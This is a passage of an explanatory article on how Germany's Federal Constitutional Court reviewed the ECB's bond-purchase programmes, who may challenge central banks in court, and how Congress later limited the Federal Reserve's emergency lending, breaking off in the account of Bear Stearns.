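| Is the aim lawful? | Yes, inflation just under 2% is an acceptable reading of price stability | Yes, in principle |
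| Are purchases suitable? | Yes, the ECB relied on studies and on the practice of other central banks | Yes, despite doubts about their effect |
| Are they necessary? | Yes, nothing showed that a smaller or shorter programme would have worked as well | Unclear, because the ECB did not say which burdens it had considered |
| Are the disadvantages acceptable? | Yes, the ECB had weighed the interests and limited the risk of losses | Unknown, because the ECB did not show that it had weighed the economic effects |
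| What evidence is enough? | Careful analysis and reasons that are not plainly wrong | The same, plus a reasoned comparison of monetary benefits and economic effects, kept up to date as the programme grows |
| What is the result? | The PSPP is valid | The decisions are ultra vires unless the ECB supplies the comparison, and the PSPP's actual proportionality remains open |

The same bond purchases would probably have passed both tests if the ECB's decision had estimated how much they would cost savers, how many jobs they would protect and how far they might weaken governments' efforts to reform, and had explained why the Governing Council accepted those effects.

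Suppose the estimates showed that further purchases would hardly raise inflation while the costs kept growing, and the ECB continued anyway. Under manifest-error review, challengers would have to prove that the disadvantages were plainly excessive. Under the German standard, the ECB would have met its duty to explain, and the judges would have to decide whether the way it weighed benefits against costs was acceptable. The German judges acknowledged that the bank has some discretion in weighing them, but did not say how much, or how detailed its explanation had to be.

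## What happened when the German court defied the EU court?

In May 2020 the German judges refused to follow *Weiss*, the EU court's answer to the questions they had asked it about the PSPP. They had claimed the power to review EU acts since the 1990s, but they had never before declared an EU court ruling ultra vires (Verfassungsblog, *A Matter of Principle*, 2021).

### From Maastricht to *Honeywell*

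The German court holds that EU law applies in Germany because the German parliament approved the EU treaties. In its 1993 review of the Maastricht Treaty, the court concluded that it could check whether EU institutions stayed within the powers that parliament had transferred. It confirmed this in its 2009 review of the Treaty of Lisbon, which reorganised the EU. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the judgment of the Second Senate of 30 June 2009* (2009) describe the EU as a close, long-term association of states that "remain sovereign".

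Observers then wondered whether the court wanted an open conflict or would again threaten one without acting, according to *German Federal Constitutional Court* (2011), a note on the court's next major decision. That decision, *Honeywell*, was about employment contracts. German employers could hire people above a certain age for a fixed term without giving a reason, and Germany had lowered that age from 58 to 52 to help older unemployed people find work. A car parts supplier hired 56 unemployed people for fixed terms, 13 of them aged 52 or older, and one of the 13 sued to keep his job.

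While his case was going through the courts, the EU court held in a different case, *Mangold* (2005), that the German rule discriminated by age. It told German courts to set the rule aside, even though Germany still had time left to implement the relevant EU directive. Germany's Federal Labour Court followed *Mangold*, and the supplier lost. The supplier then complained to the Constitutional Court that *Mangold* was ultra vires.

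The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the complaint and made such challenges hard to win. Its *Headnotes to the Order of the Second Senate of 6 July 2010* (2010) set out the conditions a challenge must meet. The EU court must first have the chance to rule on the act in question. The act must also manifestly exceed the EU's powers and significantly shift the division of powers to the detriment of the member states. The German judges must respect the EU court's methods and allow it "a certain margin of error".

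The German judges did not decide whether the EU court had reasoned well in *Mangold*. They held that even an indefensible interpretation would not have been enough to show that the EU court had exceeded its powers, unless it in effect created new powers for the EU. The EU court had not taken a new field away from the member states, because their governments, including Germany's, had already agreed on a directive against age discrimination.

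### How the court set *Weiss* aside

The German judges could not hold that the ECB had exceeded its powers while *Weiss* was binding, so they first examined whether the EU court had kept to its own mandate. That mandate is to ensure that EU institutions and member states observe the law when they interpret and apply the treaties. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 5 May 2020* (2020), the EU court exceeds it if its interpretation of the treaties is incomprehensible and therefore arbitrary.

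Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found that the EU court had exceeded its powers. The EU court had disregarded the PSPP's actual economic effects when it assessed proportionality, an approach the German judges called "simply untenable from a methodological perspective". They argued that the breach was also structurally significant because such lenient review would let the ECB gradually extend its own powers. They concluded that *Weiss* did not bind them on this point, carried out their own review, and found that the ECB had not weighed the programme's side effects. The judges voted seven to one for the decision, according to the law firm Freshfields' briefing *The ECB's bond purchase programme in the crosshairs* (2020).

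It is doubtful whether the German court's 2020 ruling met the conditions in *Honeywell*. The German court had consulted the EU court in 2017, but it could have sent a second set of questions raising its objection about the missing weighing directly. It also departed from *Honeywell* by basing its case mainly on the EU court's poor reasoning. In *Honeywell* it had been ready to overlook a poorly reasoned ruling if that ruling gave the EU no new powers.

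The German judges still had to show a significant shift of power, and their own remedy made this harder. They said the ECB could cure the breach by explaining why the side effects were acceptable, but a breach that a written explanation can cure has hardly changed who holds which powers. The judges were more worried that later programmes would also escape a serious check if *Weiss* stood. The fear was reasonable, given how fast the purchases had grown. But *Honeywell* requires the shift to have resulted from the act under review, and the judges relied heavily on what the ECB might do next.

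### The three-month deadline

The German court cannot give orders to the ECB, so it ordered the German government and the Bundestag to take steps to get the ECB to assess the PSPP's proportionality. It also barred the Bundesbank from taking part in the programme after a transitional period of no more than three months, unless the ECB's Governing Council adopted a new decision showing "in a comprehensible and substantiated manner" that the monetary aims were not disproportionate to the economic and fiscal effects. Without such a decision, the Bundesbank would also have had to sell the bonds it had already bought, though over a long period and in coordination with the other central banks.

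The ECB's Statute obliges national central banks to follow the ECB's instructions, but the German court had told the Bundesbank to stop following them unless the ECB explained itself. If the ECB had done nothing by early August, the Bundesbank would have had to break either EU law as the EU court interprets it or German constitutional law as the German court interprets it. If it had withdrawn, the PSPP would have lost the central bank that bought most of its German bonds.

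### Who has the last word on EU law?

The main objection to the ruling was that EU law must have one final interpreter. A spokesman for the European Commission, the EU's executive, told Reuters that EU law has primacy over national law and that the EU court's judgments bind national courts (Siebold 2021, *Berlin faces legal steps as EU aims to ensure primacy*). Under primacy, courts must set aside national rules that conflict with EU law. Without it, the same ECB decision might be valid in France and void in Germany, and the euro area could not have a single monetary policy. The EU court publicly responded to the German judgment, a step that Bloomberg's *EU makes peace with Germany after top court attacked bloc's law* called unprecedented.

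The German court accepts the primacy of EU law in general. In *Honeywell* it agreed that the EU could not exist as a community of law unless its rules had the same effect everywhere. But it bases that primacy in Germany on the Basic Law, which allows parliament to transfer powers to the EU. EU institutions therefore cannot claim primacy for acts that go beyond the powers parliament transferred. On this view, the states remain masters of the treaties, which give the EU court its authority.

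Amending the EU treaties requires unanimity, so if the EU court reads them in a way that enlarges the EU's powers, a single government that likes the result can block an amendment to reverse it. This is a good reason to want some outside check, but it does not explain why one country's court should provide it. The euro area had 19 members in 2020, and a German ruling that disrupted the PSPP would have affected people in the other 18, who had no say in choosing Germany's judges or writing its constitution.

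A DCU Brexit Institute commentary (2021) warned that other top courts could easily exploit the German ruling as a precedent, especially in member states where the rule of law was in decline. The Commission called the judgment "a serious precedent" for courts in other countries, according to DW's *EU launches infringement proceedings against Germany*.

Poland and Hungary were the obvious candidates to follow the German court's example, because both were in dispute with the EU over its founding values. The European Commission's *December infringements package* (2021) reports that the EU court had ruled in 2019 that Poland broke EU law by lowering the retirement age of Supreme Court judges already in office, and that the Commission was pursuing Hungary over restrictions on content about LGBTIQ people. A court friendly to such a government could declare an unwelcome EU ruling incomprehensible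 and refuse to follow it. The *Honeywell* conditions would be little protection, because the same court would decide whether they were met.

The German judges ruled against their own government and parliament, whereas the fear was that other national courts would use the same argument to help theirs. But the argument does not depend on a court's independence, and the EU would have struggled to explain why only some national courts could use it.

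### How the ECB gave its reasons

In a statement on the day of the judgment, the ECB (2020) took note of the ruling, said it remained committed to its mandate, and recalled that the EU court had found in 2018 that the bank was acting within that mandate. It did not promise any explanation. Under EU law, only the EU court can annul the ECB's acts, so the bank could maintain that it had no obligation to the German judges.

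The Governing Council nevertheless discussed the proportionality of its bond purchases at its meeting on 3 and 4 June. According to the published account, it did so because of the bank's forthcoming strategy review and because it wanted to explain its deliberations more fully to the public. Business Recorder's *Hitting back at German court challenge, ECB defends bond buys* described the discussion as an indirect response to the ruling.

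According to the account, the ECB must consider how much a measure contributes to its monetary aim, what unintended side effects it may have, and whether another measure would be as effective with a better balance between contribution and side effects. Members thought research had shown the PSPP to be effective, as it had lowered market interest rates, which led to more bank lending and eventually to higher growth and inflation. They also recognised that low rates can encourage excessive risk-taking, reduce banks' profits, keep inefficient firms alive and lower returns for savers and insurers.

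One of the Council's two main reasons for accepting these effects was that low interest rates came largely from long-term changes such as ageing populations and weak productivity growth. In its view, these changes had lowered the natural interest rate, the underlying level that determines how much a given policy rate stimulates the economy, and the PSPP was responsible only for pushing rates below that level. If savers used to earn 3%, the natural rate has fallen to 0.5% and the purchases bring the market rate down to zero, on this reasoning the ECB caused half a percentage point of the savers' loss and long-term changes caused the other 2.5 points.

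Its other reason was that the economy should be compared with one in which the ECB had bought no bonds. Savers earned less interest, but some also had jobs or higher wages because of the purchases. Members saw no convincing evidence that low rates had kept unviable firms in business. They also discussed the danger that governments might come to depend on the central bank, and relied on the capital key and the purchase limits to contain it. One view was that markets would discipline governments less if the Eurosystem became the main holder of their bonds.

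Members broadly agreed that the benefits had so far "clearly outweighed" the side effects. They added that this might change over time and that the ECB should keep reassessing its measures.

This discussion covers most of the effects on the German court's list and adds the benefits that the court had left out. But it omits house prices and tenants, and it gives no figures for what savers lost or how many jobs the purchases protected. Readers can therefore follow the argument but cannot check whether the benefits outweighed the harms. The German court had asked for a new decision, but the two decisions on the older purchase programmes only continued the purchases and reinvestments already under way, and the weighing appears only in the record of the discussion.

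### From the Bundesbank to the Bundestag

The ECB still had to get its reasons to the German authorities without accepting that a German court could demand them. It could do this through the Bundesbank, which belongs to the Eurosystem and could ask the ECB for those reasons. On 24 June the Governing Council allowed the Bundesbank to give confidential documents about the PSPP to the German government, which could show them to the Bundestag under suitable security.

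According to the decision introduced by the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of the Second Senate of 29 April 2021* (2021), the finance ministry received the documents on 26 June and sent eight of them to the president of the Bundestag the same day. In its covering letter, the ministry had already concluded that the ECB had weighed the interests in a comprehensible way. Members of parliament could read the documents in the Bundestag's secret records office from that weekend, and several of them became public on 29 June.

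On 2 July a broad majority in the Bundestag resolved that the ECB had met the court's requirements. The governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats had proposed the resolution with the opposition Free Democrats and Greens. The right-wing AfD voted against it and the Left Party abstained. Four members of parties that supported the resolution explained their no votes, saying that the documents were insufficient, in English and partly secret.

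On 3 August, two days before the three months ended, the Bundesbank wrote to one of the complainants that its board agreed with the government and the Bundestag, and that the bank would continue to buy bonds under the PSPP.

This settlement let each institution keep its legal position. The ECB had only published an account of its own meeting and shared papers with the Bundesbank, a member of its own system, so it had not formally obeyed the German court. The German authorities could say they had obtained the assessment the court wanted. The settlement worked because the German government, the parliamentary majority and the Bundesbank all wanted the programme to continue.

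### Why the court refused to enforce its judgment

Some of the complainants did not accept this outcome. One group of more than 1,700 people asked the court to make the government and the Bundestag show how they had remedied the violation, and to give the group access to the secret documents. Another complainant asked the court to declare that the German authorities still had to press the ECB for an adequate assessment, and that the Bundesbank must stop buying bonds.

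The court dismissed these applications on 29 April 2021. It held that an enforcement order may only give effect to the original judgment and cannot deal with later events. To decide whether the ECB's discussion and the Bundestag's vote were good enough, the judges would have had to review new facts, which would require the complainants to bring a new case. The 2020 judgment also had not given the complainants a right to see the documents.

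The judges added that the applications would have failed anyway. The government and the Bundestag have wide discretion in how they carry out such a judgment, and they violate their duty only if they do nothing or take measures that are plainly inadequate. The ministry wrote its letter on the day the documents arrived, but the court found it plausible that the ministry had already been examining the matter for several weeks. It noted that there were no detailed records of the government's contacts with the Governing Council. It also accepted that the ECB had carried out a proportionality assessment, but said it did not have to decide whether the assessment met the substantive requirements "in every respect".

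The procedural reasoning is sound, because courts should not use an enforcement application to try a new dispute, and politicians may reasonably choose how to approach an independent central bank. Still, the result seems inconsistent with the 2020 judgment, in which the German court criticized the EU court for reviewing the ECB too leniently. The German court then reviewed its own authorities' response with a test that almost any activity would pass. It never said whether the PSPP was proportionate, and the complainants, who had won in 2020 because reasons were missing, could not read all of the reasons later provided.

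### The Commission's case against Germany

On 9 June 2021, 13 months after the judgment, the Commission started an infringement procedure, which allows it to take a member state to the EU court for breaking EU law. As the first step, it sent Germany a letter of formal notice and gave it two months to reply. In its announcement, reposted by IEU Monitoring, the Commission accused Germany of violating the principles of autonomy, primacy, effectiveness and uniform application of EU law. It also objected that the German judges had declared *Weiss* ultra vires without referring the matter back to the EU court. According to Rocha's guide to the procedure, the Commission believed that the April 2021 order had not undone the breach.

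Germany replied on 3 August, as a published request for the correspondence, *(Follow-up) Infringement action concerning German Constitutional Court's PSPP judgment*, records. The Commission closed the case on 2 December and gave three reasons:

- Germany formally recognised the primacy and uniform application of EU law.
- It recognised that the EU court's decisions are final and binding, and that only the EU court can review the legality of EU acts. German courts could therefore not do so in response to constitutional complaints.
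- The government promised to use all the means at its disposal to prevent another ultra vires finding.

Giegerich (2021), in *All's well that ends well*, described the procedure as "politically highly charged", and both sides had reason to end it. If the Commission had gone further, the EU court would have had to judge a dispute about its own authority. A ruling against Germany would have left the government responsible for a Constitutional Court judgment it had no power to reverse.

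The German government's promises are weaker than they appear. It can argue in court against an ultra vires finding and try to resolve a conflict with the ECB before the judges rule, but it cannot order them to stop hearing constitutional complaints about EU acts. The judges have continued to hear such complaints, most recently in the PEPP cases of 2026.

### Did the judgment change how the ECB decides?

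The June 2020 account is the clearest evidence that it did. Members said the proportionality of "any monetary policy measure" depends on both its contribution to the aim and its side effects, so they applied the requirement beyond the PSPP. The ECB's chief economist, Philip Lane, also presented the pandemic purchases as proportionate at that meeting, although the German court had expressly excluded them from its judgment.

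The ECB would probably have published something about the side effects of its newer tools even without the German court's judgment. It had announced its strategy review in January 2020, more than three months before the judgment, and had said it would examine those side effects. The judgment made the matter urgent and linked it to proportionality, a legal term that a complainant can base a case on.

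The German government and the Bundestag must also keep monitoring PSPP purchases. This gives the ECB a reason to record how it weighs a programme's benefits against its drawbacks, since a large programme without such a record would invite another challenge in Germany. But the bank decides how much detail to publish. It could easily repeat a short statement that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks at each meeting, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had really assessed them.

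### The recovery fund and a milder test

The German court had a chance to apply its doctrine again when the EU decided to borrow up to €750 billion (in 2018 prices) to help member states recover from the pandemic, with up to €390 billion for grants and other spending and up to €360 billion for loans. Complainants challenged the German law that approved the plan, arguing that the treaties did not allow the EU to borrow on this scale. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected their complaints by six votes to one and explained its reasons in a press release, *Constitutional complaints challenging the Act Ratifying the EU Own Resources Decision* (2022).

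The majority had serious doubts about the borrowing. The treaties give the EU no specific power to borrow on capital markets. The EU relied on a provision for exceptional crises, but at least 37% of the money was for climate targets, and about 10% was for existing EU programmes unconnected with the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022 the authorised borrowing exceeded the EU's regular budget, although the treaties treat revenue other than the EU's own resources as an exception.

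The judges still let the plan stand. They held that an EU institution manifestly exceeds its powers only if no serious legal view could support what it did. They could not clearly rule out that the treaties allowed the borrowing, because it was limited in amount and time, tied to the consequences of the pandemic, and smaller than the regular budget over the whole seven-year budget period. They did not send any questions to the EU court, which they thought unlikely to read the EU's powers more narrowly than they did.

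| | *Honeywell* (2010) | PSPP (2020) | Recovery fund (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the complainants attacked | An EU court ruling on age discrimination | The ECB's bond purchases | EU borrowing of up to €750 billion |
| Had the EU court ruled on it? | Yes, in *Mangold* | Yes, in *Weiss* | No, and the German court did not ask |
| The German judges' view of the legal reasoning | Left open | Untenable | Doubtful but defensible |
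| Result | No ultra vires act | Ultra vires | No ultra vires act |

*Weiss* would probably have survived the 2022 test. The German judges had conceded in 2020 that the EU court often reviews proportionality lightly, so it is hard to argue that no serious legal view supported its approach to the ECB. The cases differ, though, because the borrowing plan needed every member state's approval and the Bundestag had voted for it, whereas no parliament had approved the PSPP. A court that aims to protect parliament's control over transfers of power has less reason to intervene when parliament has agreed.

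Justice Müller, who dissented, thought the majority had retreated too far. He argued that if the judges had so many doubts, they should at least have asked the EU court what the treaties meant. In his view, they risked making ultra vires review meaningless by asking only whether a breach was obvious, without first working out the correct interpretation. He also doubted that the borrowing was a one-off, because the finance minister had told the Bundestag it was a necessary step towards a fiscal union.

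His point about the reference is persuasive. The majority had little to lose by referring questions to the EU court, and the answers might have set a clear limit on future borrowing. On the threshold, though, the majority was closer to *Honeywell*, which had reserved ultra vires findings for plain and serious breaches. The drawback is that an EU institution can now act on a doubtful legal basis and expect the German court to accept it, as long as lawyers can make a respectable argument for it.

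## Who may challenge a central bank in court?

Standing is the legal right to bring a case, and German courts grant it far more widely in disputes about the ECB than the EU's own courts do. The people who challenged the PSPP in Germany relied on their right to vote and did not have to show that the programme had cost them any money.

### How the right to vote became a right to challenge the ECB

Article 38(1) of the Basic Law guarantees free and equal elections to the Bundestag. In its 1993 judgment on the Maastricht Treaty, the German court reasoned that this right would mean little if the Bundestag had nothing left to decide. It therefore held that voters can object if Germany transfers so much power to the EU that it violates the core of democracy, which Article 79(3) protects even from constitutional amendment. The court heard one voter's complaint on this basis but found the treaty compatible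 with the Basic Law.

The Maastricht complaint was about a transfer that parliament had approved. An ultra vires act raises a different problem, because nobody approved it. The court's reasoning on such acts runs as follows:

- The EU can gain a new power only if the member states amend the treaties or use a similar procedure, and in Germany this requires the legislature to act.
- If an EU institution simply takes the power, the Bundestag never votes on it.
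- Voters then lose the influence they would have had through the Bundestag.
- The German government and the Bundestag must protect voters from this loss, so a voter can complain if they do nothing.

The duty in the last step is called the responsibility for European integration (*Integrationsverantwortung*). The court developed it in its 2009 judgment on the Treaty of Lisbon. Under this duty, the government and parliament remain answerable for how the EU uses its powers after they have approved a treaty. Knecht's *Breaking with Lisbon* describes how the court has shaped European integration mainly by setting limits derived from the German principle of democracy.

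During the euro crisis, the court could usually protect voters by insisting that the Bundestag approve each rescue measure. It could not do this with ECB decisions, because the ECB's independence means that no parliament can veto them. In its January 2014 reference on the OMT complaints, the court found another way to involve the Bundestag. It held that voters may demand action from the government and the Bundestag if an EU institution exceeds its powers in a manifest and structurally significant way. The government could, for example, sue in the EU court, and the Bundestag could question ministers or pass a resolution.

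The complaint is therefore always against German authorities. In a case about the ECB's purchases of corporate bonds, some complainants objected that it was "simply impracticable" that they could not challenge the ECB's decisions directly. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) rejected their argument in *Erfolglose Verfassungsbeschwerden gegen das Programm der EZB zum Ankauf von Vermögenswerten* (2020), repeating its settled rule that a constitutional complaint cannot target an EU measure directly.

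The PSPP case showed that a voter can use this route to oblige German authorities to oppose an ultra vires act. According to the Federal Constitutional Court, they must try to have the act withdrawn and limit its impact in Germany for as long as it has effect.

### Two judges who would have refused the case

Judges Gertrude Lübbe-Wolff and Michael Gerhardt dissented from the 2014 reference to the EU court. Both thought their own court should have dismissed the OMT challenges as inadmissible.

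Lübbe-Wolff warned that in trying to secure the rule of law, "a court may happen to exceed judicial competence". She objected mainly to courts imposing a duty to act. A court can tell a government to stop doing something unlawful, but the Basic Law does not specify what a government or parliament must do when the ECB announces a bond programme. They might sue, protest, negotiate or wait, and she thought judges had no legal standard for choosing among these options. She also thought it democratically questionable for a few German judges to make a decision with incalculable consequences for the whole euro area.

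German law generally lets people sue over their own rights but does not give everyone a claim to have public bodies obey the law. Gerhardt argued that the majority was making such a general claim possible by treating any serious excess of EU power as a violation of every voter's rights. He thought that the Bundestag was free to decide not to oppose OMT, and that voters who disagreed could say so at the next election.

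Gerhardt's argument is strong where the Bundestag has looked at a programme and accepted it, but weaker where the Bundestag has ignored the question, because voters then have no decision to judge. The majority could also reply that if a parliament may not give away powers by a simple vote, it may not do so by staying silent.

What happened after the PSPP judgment supports Lübbe-Wolff's view. The court accepted almost any serious effort by the German authorities, and a stricter court would have had to tell politicians how to deal with an independent central bank.

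### Private applicants in the EU courts

The EU treaties allow direct challenges to the ECB's legal acts but treat some applicants very differently from others. All applicants normally have only two months to sue.

| Who sues | What they must show to be heard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A member state's government | No interest of its own | The United Kingdom, on the location of clearing houses |
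| A firm that received an ECB decision | That the decision was addressed to it | Crédit lyonnais, on its leverage ratio |
| Anyone else | Direct concern and usually individual concern | Sven von Storch and others, on OMT |

A measure is of direct concern to people if it changes their legal position by itself and leaves the authorities that carry it out no real choice. Individual concern is harder to prove. Since *Plaumann*, a 1963 case brought by an importer of clementines, applicants have had to show that the measure affects them because of something that distinguishes them from everyone else, much as if it had been addressed to them. The importer failed because anyone could have gone into the clementine trade. The Treaty of Lisbon removed the requirement of individual concern for some general acts, but only those that need no implementing measures.

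Sven von Storch and many other applicants asked the EU's General Court to annul the ECB's OMT programme. The court dismissed their action as inadmissible in December 2013 because the programme did not directly concern them, and the Court of Justice rejected their appeal in April 2015. The ECB had only announced how it might buy bonds, and further steps had to follow before it bought any. Purchases might have reduced what savers earned or what their money could buy, but these economic effects would not have changed anyone's legal rights.

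The applicants would have struggled even against a programme already in operation. If bond purchases cut the interest on savings by one percentage point, a person with €50,000 in the bank would lose €500 a year. But millions of savers would be in the same position, so none of them could show individual concern. The more people a measure affects, the harder it is for any one of them to challenge it. Like the American requirement that plaintiffs show an injury of their own, this EU rule stops courts from becoming a forum for every political disagreement.

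The Court of Justice nevertheless ruled on OMT seven weeks after it rejected von Storch's appeal, because the German court had by then referred questions about the programme. A national court that asks whether an EU act is valid does not have to show that the act concerns it. So people who could not challenge the programme directly could still get a ruling on it if their national courts were willing to hear them. Article 38 made this possible in Germany, but a saver in a country without such a rule might find no court to refer the question.

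Governments could bring cases instead. The United Kingdom, then a member state outside the euro, challenged an ECB policy requiring clearing houses that handled large volumes of euro trades to be located in the euro area. It had a clear reason to sue because the policy threatened business in London. The General Court annulled the requirement in March 2015 because the ECB had no power to impose it. But bond purchases make borrowing cheaper for euro-area governments, and none of them asked the EU courts to annul OMT or the PSPP. Their lack of incentive to sue is a good argument for letting others bring cases.

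### What a German complaint must contain

The German court lets any voter complain but sets a high standard for the complaint, as its June 2020 order on corporate bonds shows. The ECB began buying large companies' bonds in 2016, and in May 2020 the Eurosystem held €209.6 billion of them, about 7% of its wider asset purchase programme. Central banks could buy many of these bonds directly from the companies, and they shared any losses in full.

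A chamber of the Bundesverfassungsgericht wrote that, by buying bonds from selected companies, the central banks might be granting something like a subsidy, which would be economic policy. Only firms large enough to issue bonds could benefit, and this could distort competition with smaller ones. But the chamber said the complainants had asserted such a distortion without establishing it. They had not discussed which subsidy rules apply to EU institutions, a question on which legal scholars disagreed, or examined whether a private investor would have bought the same bonds on the same terms. Because the programme was fairly small, they also needed to show which firms and industries it affected and why the breach was structurally significant.

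The chamber refused to hear the complaints, and nobody could appeal. It had described the argument that the complainants should have developed, but would not develop it for them. This is defensible, since judges who build one party's case are poorly placed to decide it. But the court was asking a lot of people who had no access to the ECB's files.

### The pandemic cases

The Second Senate of the German court raised the requirements again in an order published on 12 November 2026. It joined the two cases against the PEPP and found both inadmissible. According to Bentzien, the AfD brought one case, and a group of citizens and companies represented by the lawyer Markus Kerber brought the other. The AfD used an *Organstreit*, a procedure in which constitutional bodies and parts of them, including parliamentary groups, litigate over their rights. Kerber's group filed a constitutional complaint.

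In its press release, the Federal Constitutional Court says that anyone who alleges an ultra vires act must engage with the arguments of the relevant actors, particularly the government, the Bundestag and, where applicable, the Bundesrat, which represents the German states. The Basic Law makes these bodies primarily responsible for preventing ultra vires acts. If they have examined a measure in substance, including whether it might exceed the EU's powers, their view is "an important factor". The challengers had not sufficiently addressed the reasons the government and the Bundestag gave for considering the PEPP lawful.

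The court can reasonably expect challengers to answer the best arguments against them, because it claims to intervene only when an EU institution has plainly exceeded its powers. It is hard to call a breach plain while ignoring the reasons why others see none. The rule also gives the Bundestag a motive to examine ECB programmes carefully, since a reasoned debate that takes the legal doubts seriously can now help to defeat a later complaint by giving challengers more to answer.

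The government and the Bundestag, however, are also the defendants. The complaint accuses them of failing to act, and the court gives weight to their own opinion that they did not need to. In 2020 the same court objected when the EU court relied on the ECB's account of its own aims. The Bundestag at least answers to voters and does not itself gain power when the ECB buys bonds. But a governing majority has reasons to approve purchases that make its own borrowing cheaper, and it will often support the government's position. Much therefore depends on how carefully the court checks that parliament really examined the measure.

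Gerhardt's view has therefore partly prevailed. Voters can still complain about the ECB, but if their representatives have considered a programme and accepted it, that now counts against the complaint.

The order does not decide whether the PEPP was legal, and it came more than four years after the ECB stopped expanding the programme. If a court took that long to uphold a complaint, it could do little about the purchases themselves, though it might still affect how the central banks hold or sell the bonds.

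### Parliament's own mandate to a minister

Three weeks later the German court decided who may enforce the limits on a minister's delegated power. Parliament often authorises ministers to make detailed rules, called regulations. Article 80 of the Basic Law requires the authorising statute to define the content, purpose and scope of that power. The statute thus gives the minister a mandate, much as the treaties give the ECB one.

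In July 2025 the agriculture minister, Alois Rainer, repealed a regulation that made farmers record the nutrients entering and leaving their farms. He did not involve the Bundestag. The Green parliamentary group argued that the fertiliser statute required the government to have such a regulation and to put any change to parliament first. The ministry replied that the interior and justice ministries had confirmed it could repeal the regulation without the Bundestag.

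On 2 December 2026 the court dismissed the case by five votes to three, as reported in dpa-AFX's *Karlsruhe weist Grünen-Klage gegen Minister Rainer ab* (2026). It held that the Basic Law gives the Bundestag no right of its own to make the government observe the statutory limits on delegated rule-making. Ann-Katrin Kaufhold, who presided, pointed out that Article 80 sets requirements for the authorising statute and does not mention the Bundestag. She added that parliament can always respond directly to a regulation, but needs more protection when the government can take steps that parliament cannot easily undo, such as sending troops abroad or concluding a treaty. The judges did not decide whether Rainer had broken the fertiliser statute.

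Judge Astrid Wallrabenstein argued in her dissent that Article 80 serves the separation of powers and that ministers may not claim rule-making powers nobody gave them. In a later version of the dpa-AFX report, the Green politician Irene Mihalic complained that the ruling let the executive bypass parliament without legal control.

Her complaint goes too far, because people whose rights a regulation affects can still contest it in the ordinary courts, and a quarter of the Bundestag's members can ask the Constitutional Court to review it. But the Greens had too few seats for that, and a repeal that frees farmers from a duty may leave nobody with a personal reason to sue. The majority's main argument is that the Bundestag can overturn a regulation by passing a law, but an opposition group gains little from this power in practice, because the parties that support the minister normally control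 the votes.

The same argument helps to justify the complaints about the ECB. The Bundestag cannot reverse an ECB decision by passing a law, so it needs a court more against the ECB than against a minister. It is still strange that a single voter can ask the Constitutional Court whether the ECB has exceeded a mandate that all the member states agreed on, while a parliamentary group cannot ask it whether a minister has exceeded a mandate that the Bundestag itself wrote.

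### Should a few persistent complainants set the agenda?

Tens of millions of German voters could in theory bring an Article 38 complaint, but the same people keep doing so. The EU court's OMT judgment is named after Peter Gauweiler, a politician from the Bavarian CSU. He and Bernd Lucke, an economist who founded the AfD and later left it, had also been challenging the PSPP since 2015, according to taz's *Karlsruhe zu EZB-Anleihe-Ankauf*. They won in 2020, but their request for the court to enforce its judgment failed in 2021, Der Spiegel reported. Before the AfD lost its case against the PEPP, its parliamentary group had lost a case against the EU's recovery fund. tagesschau's *AfD-Klage gegen EU-Coronafonds gescheitert* describes the recovery fund case as another inadmissible *Organstreit*.

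Critics can fairly object that these complainants do not represent the public. Some are politicians who want a court to give them what they could not win in the Bundestag. Complainants also decide which harms the judges hear about. If most complaints come from Germans worried about savings and public debt, a court will hear little about the benefits of cheap credit, which may be one reason the PSPP judgment's list of side effects was so one-sided. Citizens of other euro states cannot bring an Article 38 complaint.

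Still, a complainant's motive has no bearing on whether the ECB stayed within its mandate. Courts cannot open cases themselves, governments benefit from the purchases and so have little reason to sue, and the EU courts turn private applicants away. Without Gauweiler, Lucke and the thousands who signed similar complaints, courts would probably never have examined OMT or the PSPP. The ECB won most of these cases, and a programme that has survived a determined challenge in court has a better claim to be lawful than one that nobody could challenge.

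The lack of other views is a more serious problem, but restricting who may sue would not solve it. Referring the case to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg helps more, because other governments and the EU institutions can then submit their views, as eleven governments did in the case on the ECB's OMT bond-buying programme.

The German court still lets every voter complain but demands better arguments. This discourages careless complaints without requiring judges to decide whose interest in monetary policy is special enough. But it will probably not bring in new complainants. Few ordinary voters could analyse EU subsidy law or answer the government's legal position point by point, so the standard favours people with specialised lawyers and years of practice. Even they may fail to meet it, as the AfD and Kerber's group did in 2026.

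## How did Congress limit the Fed's emergency lending?

Congress narrowed the Fed's powers through legislation, whereas German voters had to persuade judges that a central bank had exceeded its powers. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress rewrote Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which the Fed had used to rescue failing firms, and told the Fed to turn the new limits into detailed rules.

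The Fed normally lends only to banks, through its discount window. A bank that is short of cash pledges assets to one of the twelve regional Reserve Banks and takes out a short-term loan. Section 13(3) lets the Reserve Banks lend to other borrowers in an emergency, if the Fed's Board of Governors authorises it.

### The law as it stood in 2008

Congress added Section 13(3) in July 1932, during the Great Depression. Thousands of banks had failed. Wheelock explains in *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers* that many of the surviving banks had become more cautious, so Fed officials worried that sound businesses could not get loans. According to the Richmond Fed, one of the regional Reserve Banks, President Herbert Hoover and members of Congress thought it was not enough to support banks that were unwilling or unable to lend.

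In the notice that published its 2015 rule on emergency lending, the Federal Reserve (2015) lists four main conditions that applied before Congress changed the law:

- The circumstances were "unusual and exigent".
- At least five members of the Board voted for the loan.
- The Reserve Bank had evidence that the borrower could not get adequate credit from other banks.
- The borrower gave security that satisfied the Reserve Bank.

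Any individual, partnership or corporation could borrow. None of the conditions capped the amount, required the borrower to be solvent or gave anyone outside the Fed a say, and the Fed judged for itself whether it had met them. The absence of these limits hardly mattered for decades. The Congressional Research Service's March 2020 report on emergency lending, *Federal Reserve*, counts 123 loans to businesses between 1932 and 1936, which totaled $1.5 million. From then until 2008, the Fed did not use the section to lend to anyone except banks and credit unions.

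### Bear Stearns, AIG and Lehman Brothers

In March 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns was about to run out of cash. JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy it but did not want some of its mortgage assets. The New York Fed therefore set up a company to buy those assets and lent it about $29 billion, with the assets as security. JPMorgan lent the company about $1 billion more and agreed to take the first losses. The Congressional Research Service points out that Section 13(3) seemed to allow only loans, but the Fed could in effect buy assets by lending to companies that it created and controlled.

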